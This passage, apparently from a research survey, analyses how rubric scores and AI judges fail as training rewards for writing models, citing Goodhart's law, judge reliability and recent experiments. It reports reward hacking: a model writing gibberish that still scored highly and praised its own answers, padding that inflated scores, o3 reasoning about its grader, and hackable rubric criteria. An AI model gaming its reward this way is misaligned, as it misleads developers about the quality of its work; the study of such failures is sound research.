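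Gao and colleagues derived Kelley's formula for reward models and concluded that random error of this kind could lower $\alpha$ but not cause the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to optimized answers being unlike the ones the smaller models had learned from. Similarly, random errors by the AI judge wouldn't by themselves explain why human scores fell at the last revision in the essay-editing experiment.

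In the follow-up *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model from 600 to 300,000. The best gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the preference labels.

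They compare reward optimization to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy information, as in the example with 16 drafts. In their theory, an ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data. If the data provides no information about an answer, that answer gets the average reward, as in Kelley's formula when reliability is zero. A real reward model may instead give an unfamiliar answer a high score, and optimization will find that answer.

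### Rare but very large errors

The argument that quality can't fall depends on large errors by the judge being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. An extremely high score then usually means that the draft was good and the judge was somewhat generous. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are much more common, so an extremely high score may be more likely to mean that the draft was ordinary and the judge made one huge mistake.

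Suppose, in another invented example, that one judge makes normal errors and has a reliability of 0.80. Another judge is perfect except that it misreads 1 draft in 200, at random, and gives it a score five standard deviations above average. Two independent readings by this second judge would correlate at about 0.88, so it looks more reliable. The table shows the expected gain from choosing the best draft, in standard deviations of true quality:

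| Number of drafts | Normal errors, reliability 0.80 | Rare misreadings, reliability 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.02 |

The second judge probably misreads none of 16 drafts, but it almost certainly misreads at least one of 1,000, and that draft wins even though its expected quality is only average. A fresh reading of the winner would usually expose the mistake, unless the judge misreads the same text the same way every time.

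*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than true quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring options. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for training that penalizes a model for moving away from its original behavior. With heavy-tailed error, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, whereas with light-tailed error, weakening the penalty keeps making the model more useful.

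The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails. A rubric score also has a maximum, so it can't have the unlimited errors that these proofs rely on. But the example above only needs a mistake big enough to score a draft above every draft that the judge read correctly.

### Reliable scores that miss quality

So far, "true score" has stood for quality, but in test theory it means only the average over repeated markings. If a judge always overrates long essays, the extra points are part of the true score. Lee and Harris treat this kind of bias as a threat to validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to. Like the halo effect, this bias can raise reliability.

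Suppose a judge's scores are the sum of quality, a preference for length, and random error, all independent and normally distributed. Quality and the preference for length each have a variance of 1, and error has a variance of 0.5. Reliability is (1 + 1)/2.5, or 0.8, but the slope for predicting quality from the score is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts is therefore expected to exceed the average draft in quality by about 0.71 standard deviations of the score. Using reliability as the slope would give 1.41, but half of that gain comes from length.

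A program that counts spelling errors has a reliability of 1, the maximum, because it gives the same count every time. If it picks the draft with the lowest count out of 16, that draft really does have the fewest errors. Whether it is also a better essay depends on the correlation between the count and quality. At a correlation of 0.3, the expected gain is 1.77 × 0.3, or 0.53 standard deviations of quality. At a correlation of zero, there is no expected gain. The correlation may have been close to zero for the AI-written GRE essays, since the models with the fewest mechanical errors weren't the ones that human raters preferred.

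Reliability is still useful because, when errors are random, it limits how strongly a score can correlate with quality. The correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the reliability, so a judge with a reliability of 0.4 can't have a correlation above 0.63, however sensible its standards are. A perfectly reliable judge can have any correlation with quality, including a negative one.

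Even the preference for length wouldn't make quality rise and then fall in this example. When everything is normally distributed, the relationship between score and quality is a straight line, so selection improves quality at every stage or at none. Quality can peak only if the relationship is curved. For example, readers might prefer longer essays up to 800 words and shorter ones after that, while the judge's scores keep rising with length. If all the essays in an agreement study have 300 to 600 words, the judge and the readers will agree well, and a developer won't be able to tell from the results that the judge overrates a 2,000-word essay.

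### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, and agreement on ordinary essays predicts only one of them well.

That one is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a measure equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise, as in the example with 16 drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating an estimate on evidence. Kelley's formula is one such correction, but it shrinks every draft's score toward the mean in the same proportion. The same draft therefore still wins, though the developer gets a more realistic estimate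 of its quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches texts for which the usual relationship no longer holds, like the 2,000-word essay. Sometimes the measure was always too simple but worked well enough over the ordinary range. In other cases the relationship changes beyond a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate, since the behavior changes sharply outside the observed range.

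Causal Goodhart comes from changing a measure directly instead of selecting on it. Well-read students tend to have both a large vocabulary and good arguments, so the student essay with the rarest words will probably be better than one picked at random. Telling a student to add rare words won't improve the argument. Kelley's formula describes picking from existing texts, but revision and reinforcement learning also change how a generator writes, so they can break the relationship that made the score informative. A judge may therefore be safe for choosing among 16 drafts but not for guiding five revisions.

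In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reasoned about what its grader would reward, which suggests that the warning was justified.

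### When effort moves to the measured task

The criteria in a rubric may differ in reliability, so the draft with the highest total score may not have the highest expected true quality. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 for conventions and 0.4 for depth. One draft is 2 points above average on depth and average on conventions, while another is 1.5 points above average on conventions and average on depth. The first has the higher total. But multiplying each draft's advantage by the reliability of that criterion gives expected true gains of 0.8 points for the first draft and 1.2 for the second.

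Giving more weight to the criteria that judges score most reliably can be a mistake when training a generator, though it makes sense when choosing among finished drafts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with a model of how employers pay workers who have several tasks. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Suppose that tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and that a teacher has limited time. Higher pay for test scores then leads the teacher to spend more time on basic skills and less on the rest. If no one can measure creative thinking, the school can't pay for it directly and can protect it only by tying less pay to test scores.

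When the measure of basic skills is perfectly reliable, the best rate of pay for it is

$$a = B_1 - k B_2$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. $k$ is the amount of effort that creative thinking loses for each unit that basic skills gain. If an extra hour is worth 1 for basic skills and 3 for creative thinking, and each hour gained by basic skills takes 20 minutes from creative thinking, then $a = 1 - 3/3 = 0$. The school should pay nothing for test scores, although they are accurate and basic skills are valuable. (If the two tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the school should pay more than basic skills are worth on their own.)

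Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why many contracts have no performance pay. A homeowner may care about a builder's attention to detail as well as finishing on time. If attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, a bonus for finishing early leads the builder to neglect it, and a fixed price works better. This assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for a language model too, since it can write with some depth before anyone rewards it.

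An AI generator doesn't get tired or need wages, so the comparison isn't exact. Criteria probably compete instead for space in the answer and influence over the training updates, so $k$ should differ a lot between them. Spelling a word correctly takes no space from an argument, so rewarding it probably does little harm. Covering more points does take space, and the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment became more complete but much less concise. Agreement between markers gives no information about $k$, so a developer has to train on the criterion and see what happens to the qualities that the reward leaves out.

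Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. For essays, that could mean rewarding a separate proofreading model for removing errors, so that the reward doesn't affect the model that develops the argument.

### Accuracy among the best responses

A single reliability figure also doesn't show where on the scale a judge makes its mistakes. Lee and Harris note that the typical size of an error varies with the score level. A judge can get a high reliability by telling terrible essays from decent ones, even if it can't tell decent ones from excellent ones. That may be good enough for a school exam, but in training the terrible drafts soon disappear, and the judge has to choose among good ones.

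Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much this matters. In their model, a response's true quality is its rank among the generator's original responses, from 0 to 1, and the judge's scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training makes a response with score $u$ more common in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. This $\beta$ isn't the one in Gao and colleagues' curve. It is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a smaller value means stronger optimization. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response that scores $u$, average quality after training is

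$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential term weights high-scoring responses most heavily. Responses in the top tenth of scores make up about 15% of what the trained model writes at $\beta = 1$, and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$, where optimization is stronger. As optimization gets stronger, mistakes in scoring these responses therefore matter more, and mistakes about the worst responses soon hardly matter.

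When Zhang and colleagues reversed the judge's ranking of the best responses, results looked acceptable under weak optimization but got worse as optimization became stronger. A judge that ranked only the top 10% correctly and misjudged all the others came close to the best possible result under moderate optimization. Their model assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, so it covers consistent mistakes but not random ones. The possible harm in the model is also limited. If the judge reverses only the top tenth, even the strongest optimization ends at the 90th percentile of the original responses.

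They then tested the idea on real rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then improved it by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria that separated them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse version used a wider range of strong models. For one medical question, two great responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

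Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each set of rubrics. The table shows how often the rubrics picked the same response as a reference judge, and how often the trained model beat a fixed competitor on medical questions:

| Rubrics | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
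| Improved with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Improved with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Improved with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Improved with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The original rubrics were much less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones. Ties count as mistakes, so 40.3% accuracy on strong responses isn't necessarily worse than guessing, and many of the errors may be cases where both responses met the same criteria. Better comparisons mostly improved accuracy on strong responses, and win rates rose too. The model's win rate started to fall after about 60 training steps with the original rubrics and about 160 with the diverse pairs.

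These results fit the theory but don't isolate it, because accuracy on weak responses also rose a little. The diverse pairs gave a higher win rate than the four great pairs despite slightly lower accuracy on strong responses, but a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so some of the improvement may come from rubrics that matched its preferences more closely.

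Student essays may be a poor guide for the same reason. Current models rarely write anything as weak as the bottom half of the essays in a school exam, but a judge's agreement with teachers on that exam comes partly from telling those weak essays apart from better ones, which it will rarely have to do in training. Agreement on the generator's highest-scoring drafts would predict better, but a developer would have to keep measuring it as the drafts changed.

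## Whether subjective writing traits drift in current models

Training on judged quality improved AI writing in several recent experiments, and it doesn't generally seem to make the writing worse. But most of that evidence comes from AI judges, and hardly any studies have asked human readers about style, depth and originality separately. It is therefore hard to tell whether GPT-3.5's poor results on subjective criteria in the essay-editing experiment still apply to current models.

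### Writing that improved under a rubric reward

The weighted sum that made medical answers worse in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised writing scores substantially. The researchers trained two small open models on writing rubrics and tested them on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, each with its own criteria. The score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.9 to 68.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

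WritingBench also uses rubrics, so two AI judges compared the trained and untrained models' texts without a rubric. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 292 and never preferred the untrained one. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 266 and the untrained one in 4. The remaining pairs were ties or inconsistent verdicts. In medicine, both judges had mostly preferred the untrained model.

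No people read these texts. The judges were told to consider whether a text did what the user asked, suited that user, was accurate and avoided unnecessary length, so they weren't looking for literary quality. A separate score for appropriateness rose by 16 points, but one of its four criteria was whether the text separates supported claims from uncertain ones, which hardly applies to a short story. The results are good evidence that there was no general collapse in writing, but only weak evidence about voice or originality.

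The researchers say they don't know why writing improved. The reward did encourage padding, since adding relevant but unrequested material raised it by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine. Perhaps a small model's stories and reports are thin to begin with and benefit from more development, while a reply about a baby's fever doesn't. Training the smaller model to imitate good responses raised its WritingBench score to 63.9, almost as high as reinforcement learning did, so much of the gain may reflect how much room the model had to improve.

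### Whether judges recognize good writing

These scores are only as good as the judges' taste, which is hard to test because good writing also tends to have fewer errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove that difference by filtering out responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. The responses came from 20 AI models and covered eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. Trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative enough to publish).

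The result was WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. For a pair to qualify, at least two of three annotators had to prefer the same response, and the scores had to differ by at least a point. The table shows how often each kind of judge picked the response that the annotators preferred, when guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
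| Four reward models that only output a score | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Three reward models that reason before scoring | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% |
| Fourteen general AI models | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

The score-only reward models averaged 52.7% and the general models 53.9%. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but only one of the three scored that high, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't help the general models either, so something else about the best reward model probably explains its higher score.

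Some judges clearly did better or worse than guessing, which the averages also hide. Doubao-1.5-Pro was right on 68.7% of the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, which is too low to be chance and suggests that it favored something the annotators disliked. Training a generator with o3 as the judge could push it away from what those annotators want.

Ying and colleagues describe the benchmark's responses as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Two different reward models have identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Some of the large differences between genres may be due to chance, since the percentages for English scripts are consistent with a sample of only about 23 pairs.

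It is also hard to tell how firmly the annotators agreed. The rule that at least two of the three must prefer the same response excludes little, because this always happens when all three have a preference. The one-point gap removes more close calls. The published accuracies also don't separate creativity from style or emotional effect, although *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, reports that the annotators scored all three qualities.

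AI judges did better on stories written by people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts and vote for stories they like. In each pair, the story with more votes was also posted later, so it hadn't won just by being visible for longer. The researchers also removed pairs until shorter and longer stories won equally often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the winner 73% of the time. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%, or 72% if they had to explain their choice first.

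Fein and colleagues then tested a reward model under optimization. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest in each set. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. Claude's choices matched the workers' no better than chance.

Selecting stories by their reward model score improved them only slightly. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 64 would be about 4.7 standard deviations apart, and readers would be expected to notice a gap that large if the reward model were a good judge. Either the reward model is much worse at judging AI stories than human ones, or the 64 stories were too similar for readers to have a strong preference.

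### Rewards for literary quality

Training puts more pressure on a judge than choosing among 64 stories does. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a reward model on 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts and used it to train writing models, mostly for Chinese. A second AI model checked whether each text met all the constraints in its prompt, such as a word limit or a required sentence. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter model, with Claude 4 Sonnet scoring WritingBench from 1 to 10:

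| Reward | WritingBench | Instructions (ComplexBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Judged quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Rewarding only quality made the texts much longer, over 1,400 tokens on average, and the model followed instructions less well. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is displacement, because the reward didn't cover the constraints. Claude's scores for quality rose as well, so there is no clear sign of drift, though Claude may also like long texts. (The paper's text gives the quality-only WritingBench score as 6.35, not 7.05, which would make the gain much smaller.)

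RLMR, their own method, subtracts a penalty from any text that breaks a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put every such text below the average of its group:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts in the group, $k$ is how many of them break a constraint, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among those that do, and $\gamma$ is how far below the group's average the text with that score should end up. Suppose three drafts score 8, 7 and 4 for quality, the best one breaks the word limit, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, and subtracting it from the first draft's score leaves 4, 7 and 4. The average is now 5, so training encourages only the second draft.

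In one test, models had to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, using set opening and closing sentences. The model trained only on quality wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The model trained on the average of the two rewards included both sentences but filled the space between them with stock phrases.

People rated 200 of the texts. They preferred RLMR's texts to the quality-only model's in 45.5% of comparisons and to the averaged-reward model's in 33.5%, with ties allowed. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which matches neither figure. The raters scored instruction following, content and overall usefulness. Only the descriptions of the highest scores mention originality, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it improved.

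*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports a similar trade-off in Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks. The model did better than its starting model on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on IFEval and IFBench.

Drift is much easier to see in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward model that gives each text a single score. The trained model's writing became largely unreadable gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of any model the paper tested. A high WritingBench score therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a newer judge that may be harder to fool. *Writer-R1* (2026), another experiment in training writing models on rubrics, also bases its main results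 on AI evaluators, including a small model built to score WritingBench.

The model also learned to praise its own responses, which included an average of 417 tokens explaining how well they met the user's request, compared with 58 for a model trained on comparisons. To train the second model, Jia and colleagues used a judge that reads two texts, writes principles for comparing them, and then scores both. Each text earned +1 if it beat a text picked at random from the same group and −1 if it didn't. *UniCreative* (2026) also trains writing models on comparisons, arguing that comparisons give less reward for mere length.

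The judge that the model exploited was, surprisingly, the more accurate one on ordinary texts. It matched human preferences on 64.7% of creative writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the comparison judge. Agreement with humans before training was evidently a poor guide to how well either judge would hold up. However, the training algorithms also differed, so the choice of judge may not fully explain why the comparison judge held up better.

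Human raters compared 166 responses from Writing-R1, which Jia and colleagues trained using comparisons, beginning with a stronger starting model. The raters judged 47 responses better than the starting model's, 13 worse and 106 about the same. Against a model trained from the same start with the single-score judge, they judged 28 better, 18 worse and 120 the same, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters therefore noticed an improvement over the starting model, but Jia and colleagues don't say in which traits.

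### What expert readers prefer

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has the best recent result for training on subjective criteria. It trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories, using rubrics aligned with expert judgments and a target length within about 15% of the human author's. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases, but they may have recognized the trained model's style.

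*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked readers, including experts, to compare imitations of well-known authors by AI and by writers trained in graduate creative writing programs. Readers preferred the imitations by AI trained on books. This suggests that models can learn a style readers like, but these models learned it from books rather than from a judge's scores, so the result isn't evidence that a style criterion stays reliable when models optimize for it.

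Experts didn't always prefer the AI. All three who compared imitations of Junot Díaz thought the human writer came closer to his style. One complained that the AI used too many "overwrought metaphors" and dwelt on the narrator's feelings, while Díaz's narrator is chatty and describes what people do. An AI judge with a criterion like "uses vivid figurative language" might well reward those metaphors.

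Asking experts to approve an AI judge's scores is a much weaker test than asking them to score the texts blind. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the scores AI judges gave to creative writing, along with the judges' reasons, and agreed with 89.3% of them. A reader who has just seen a plausible argument for a 7 may accept that score even if they would have given the story a 5 on their own.

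### Stories that become more alike

A judge or reader who sees one story at a time can't tell whether the model writes the same story for everyone. Suppose a model responds to fifty prompts with stories about a lonely clockmaker. Each story might deserve a good originality score by itself, but the fifty together would not.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimated how many distinct kinds of story a model writes in response to a prompt. The number fell from 6.9 before the final stages of training to about 2.6 after them, but the trained models won more than 97% of comparisons with the original model. A version trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for creative writing kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

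This is displacement, since the comparisons reward the quality of each story and nothing rewards variety across stories. Better judges of single stories wouldn't fix it, and human judges might contribute to it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that attributes the loss of variety partly to annotators' preference for familiar text, and other research that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data.

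A developer can reward variety directly. One method tested in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies a story's quality score by its distance from the other stories in its group. Two stories that each score 0.8 for quality, with distances of 0.1 and 0.5, would earn rewards of 0.08 and 0.40. The quality score comes from a reward model in the Skywork family, and an older Skywork model of the same size picked the better text only 52–53% of the time on WritingPreferenceBench. The newer version may be better, but if its quality score is unreliable, an unusual story can earn a high reward without being good.

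### Telling drift from disagreement

If readers disagree about what is original, their average score may stay flat for reasons other than drift. Suppose an AI judge's originality score rises from 5 to 8 during training while the readers' average stays at 5. If nearly every reader still gives about a 5, the judge is rewarding something readers don't see. If half of them now give an 8 and the other half a 2, the judge's scores match the taste of only one group. A better judge might solve the first problem, but the second requires deciding which group's taste the model should be trained to match.

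Readers disagree much more about some traits than others. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated 100 AI-written responses. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.232 for craft but only 0.036 for originality. The correlation between an AI judge's scores and the raters' average scores was 0.624 for craft and 0.437 for originality.

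The correlation for originality is higher than the raters' poor agreement would suggest. If one rater's reliability is 0.036, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.10, which limits the expected correlation with any judge to about 0.32. The raters may have ranked the texts similarly but differed in how generously they scored, which would lower this agreement statistic but not the correlation. The high correlation could also be due to chance, since its margin of error extends down to 0.27, below that limit.

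Even so, averaging over many texts can reveal fairly small changes. The same raters scored texts written from complete instructions 0.19 points higher for originality than texts written from instructions delivered in pieces, with a margin of error of about 0.19 points across 50 matched pairs. A similar study could therefore detect a half-point fall in originality during training, even if its readers hardly agreed about individual texts. It would need to report the spread of scores as well as the average, because the students' lead on creative content in Park and Han's Korean study came from readers who disagreed just as much.

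Judges can also become less informative even when no model has been trained against them. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven AI judges with human readers on short Persian literary texts. For originality, the average correlation was about 0.40 for both human-written and AI-written texts. For emotion and overall creativity, it was considerably lower on AI-written texts, a drop that a developer would miss by testing a judge only on human writing.

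### The missing experiment

No one seems to have trained a current model on one criterion at a time and had blinded human readers score the writing at each stage. The 2024 essay experiment had human scores for each criterion but targeted all of them at once. The reinforcement learning studies changed the reward but either used AI judges or asked people mainly for overall preferences.

A direct test would train five copies of the same model, rewarding each for a different trait: conventions, organization, depth, style or originality. The judge and the rest of the setup would stay the same. Readers would score stories from the starting model and from four later stages of each run, without knowing which was which. With 50 stories per stage and three readers per story, the test would need 3,150 readings, not many more than the roughly 2,800 in the 2024 experiment.

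Every reader should score all five traits, including those the model wasn't trained on. If the style run raises the judge's style score but not the readers', style has drifted. If readers agree that style improved but give lower scores for depth, rewarding style has reduced depth. Repeating the style run with a stronger judge would show whether the original judge caused the problem. Showing some readers several stories from the same model would show whether its stories had become more alike.

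## Designing a rubric to serve as a reward

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer who wants to train a model on an essay rubric has to rely on evidence from other tasks, mostly in medicine and science. That evidence supports treating criteria differently depending on how each is likely to fail.

| Likely failure | Example | Design choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Correct spelling | Make it a minimum standard that earns no points | No credit for going beyond the minimum |
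| Drift | Answering an objection | Use a stronger judge or several independent ones | Higher price, and judges can share mistakes |
| Displacement | Concision, when other criteria reward added content | Penalize its loss directly | The penalty may discourage useful detail |

### Minimum standards, judges and penalties

A rubric can set a minimum standard, such as one for spelling, and give no reward to an essay that fails it. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with rules against particular tricks. When a response that broke a rule got no reward, the trained model scored 82.9 on a test of instruction following, compared with 80.8 when breaking a rule only lowered the average. But a response wrongly judged to have broken a rule also gets no reward, so a minimum standard should be one that a program or judge can apply almost without error.

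In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science runs, a stronger judge reduced undeserved credit on criteria that drift. But the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* costs 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks.

Using several cheap judges is an alternative, but averaging their scores may not be enough. In *Judging the Judges*, a plain average was no better for training than the best individual judge. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than any individual judge on medical and science tests. For essays, leaving out disputed responses could remove some of the most original ones, since readers often disagree about originality.

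The evidence for penalties is more mixed. Ryu and colleagues made small additions to a long rubric, and these hardly helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made a larger addition, a criterion about staying in scope and suiting the user, which did help.

The training judge seems to have used that criterion mostly to penalize extra material. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% when the researchers added rubric terms to them, and only 57% when they deleted the key sentence instead. A stronger judge checked a sample of the unedited answers that failed and found about half of those failures unwarranted, so a penalty needs a good judge as much as any other criterion does.

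### An invented essay rubric

Here is an invented example of how these choices change a reward. A rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and two essays score the same:

| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors of spelling or grammar | Pass | Fail (two small errors) |
| Right length | Pass | Pass |
| Five-paragraph structure | Pass | Fail |
| Accurate facts | Fail | Pass |
| Depth | Fail | Pass |
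| Reward | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Most readers would prefer essay B, but training would reward both equally. Tripling the weights of accuracy and depth would put B ahead, 0.78 to 0.33. But an accurate essay with no depth could still score 0.67 by passing every other criterion.

A stricter design turns errors and length into minimum standards. An essay must have at most three errors and be the right length, and it then earns a reward only if it is both accurate and deep:

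$$R = m \times a \times d$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the essay meets both minimum standards, $a$ is 1 if it is accurate, and $d$ is 1 if it has depth. Otherwise, each is 0. Essay A now gets 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, and essay B gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The new reward leaves out the five-paragraph criterion because a good essay can have four paragraphs or seven.

One drawback is a sparser signal. Suppose every essay meets the minimum standards, half are accurate, and a tenth of the accurate ones have depth, so one essay in twenty earns the reward. Even with a perfect judge, 44% of groups of sixteen essays would contain no rewarded essay, and the model would learn nothing from them. The signal can be even sparser in practice. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful signal in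 a retrieval task.

Giving half the reward for accuracy alone would produce some variation in nearly every group. But accurate, shallow essays would then receive some reward, though less than under the original rubric.

The other drawback is that the reward still depends on the judge of depth. Out of 1,000 essays with the same proportions, 500 are accurate and 50 of those have depth. If the judge recognizes all 50 but also credits a tenth of the 450 accurate, shallow essays, 45 of the 95 rewards go to shallow essays. Each of those mistakes now earns the whole reward, rather than the 0.2 points it added under the original rubric, so this design makes sense only if the judge rarely gives undeserved credit for depth.

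### Checking the rubric before training

A developer can find some problems by reading the rubric. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts annotate 85 rubrics from five collections, which covered creative writing as well as programming and research. The experts revised their list of problems until they found no new ones, ending with eight. The percentages show how often each problem occurred in human-written and AI-generated rubrics, and the examples are invented:

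| Problem | Example in an essay rubric | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The essay is engaging," with no explanation of what counts | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | "Takes a position, defends it and answers critics" as one yes/no item | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | "All dates are correct," with no list of the correct dates | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Five paragraphs, when the assignment doesn't ask for them | 63% | 20% |
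| Missing criteria | Nothing about a word limit that the assignment sets | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | "Cites at least eight sources," with no check that they are relevant | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Only items that any essay on the topic would pass | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant | "Has few misspellings" and "spells words correctly" as separate items | 26% | 23% |

The experts agreed with one another on 87% of labels on average. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 19 human-written and 30 AI-generated rubrics, so the difference in the share that were hackable could easily be due to chance.

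Hackable rubrics are also the hardest problem for an AI model to detect. GPT-5.2 detected most other problems moderately well, but it scored 0 on hackable rubrics, where a perfect score is 1. The best alternative method scored 0.40. A person should therefore check whether a poor response could easily get full marks, which is how Qi and colleagues define the problem.

Making a criterion less subjective can make it easier to game. If a developer defines "depth" as including an objection and a reply of at least 80 words, a model can meet the requirement with 80 empty words. One medical rubric printed in *Rubric Dropout* gives credit for using each of two names for the same elbow injury at least twice, which is easy to check but doesn't make the answer better.

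The taxonomy's practical value is also uncertain. AI judges disagreed with human preferences more often when their rubrics had more of these problems, but the correlation was only 0.16. Qi and colleagues didn't test whether fixing the problems improves training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training, and presents this as a complement to methods that work during training.

A developer can also look for flaws in a reward before training by editing some texts and seeing how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made such edits and found that mentioning a relevant item without developing it raised the writing reward by only 1.3 points out of 100, which could be chance. Padding did raise the reward, even though the padded texts passed a separate check for repetition and unhelpful material 37.5 percentage points less often than the originals.

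### Rubric Dropout

The August 2026 paper *Rubric Dropout* tests a way to reduce drift during training that needs no extra calls to the judge. At each step, the method drops a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. With 30 criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, the reward uses a different random set of about 15 criteria each time a prompt comes up. All sixteen responses to a prompt are scored on the same set, so their scores remain comparable.

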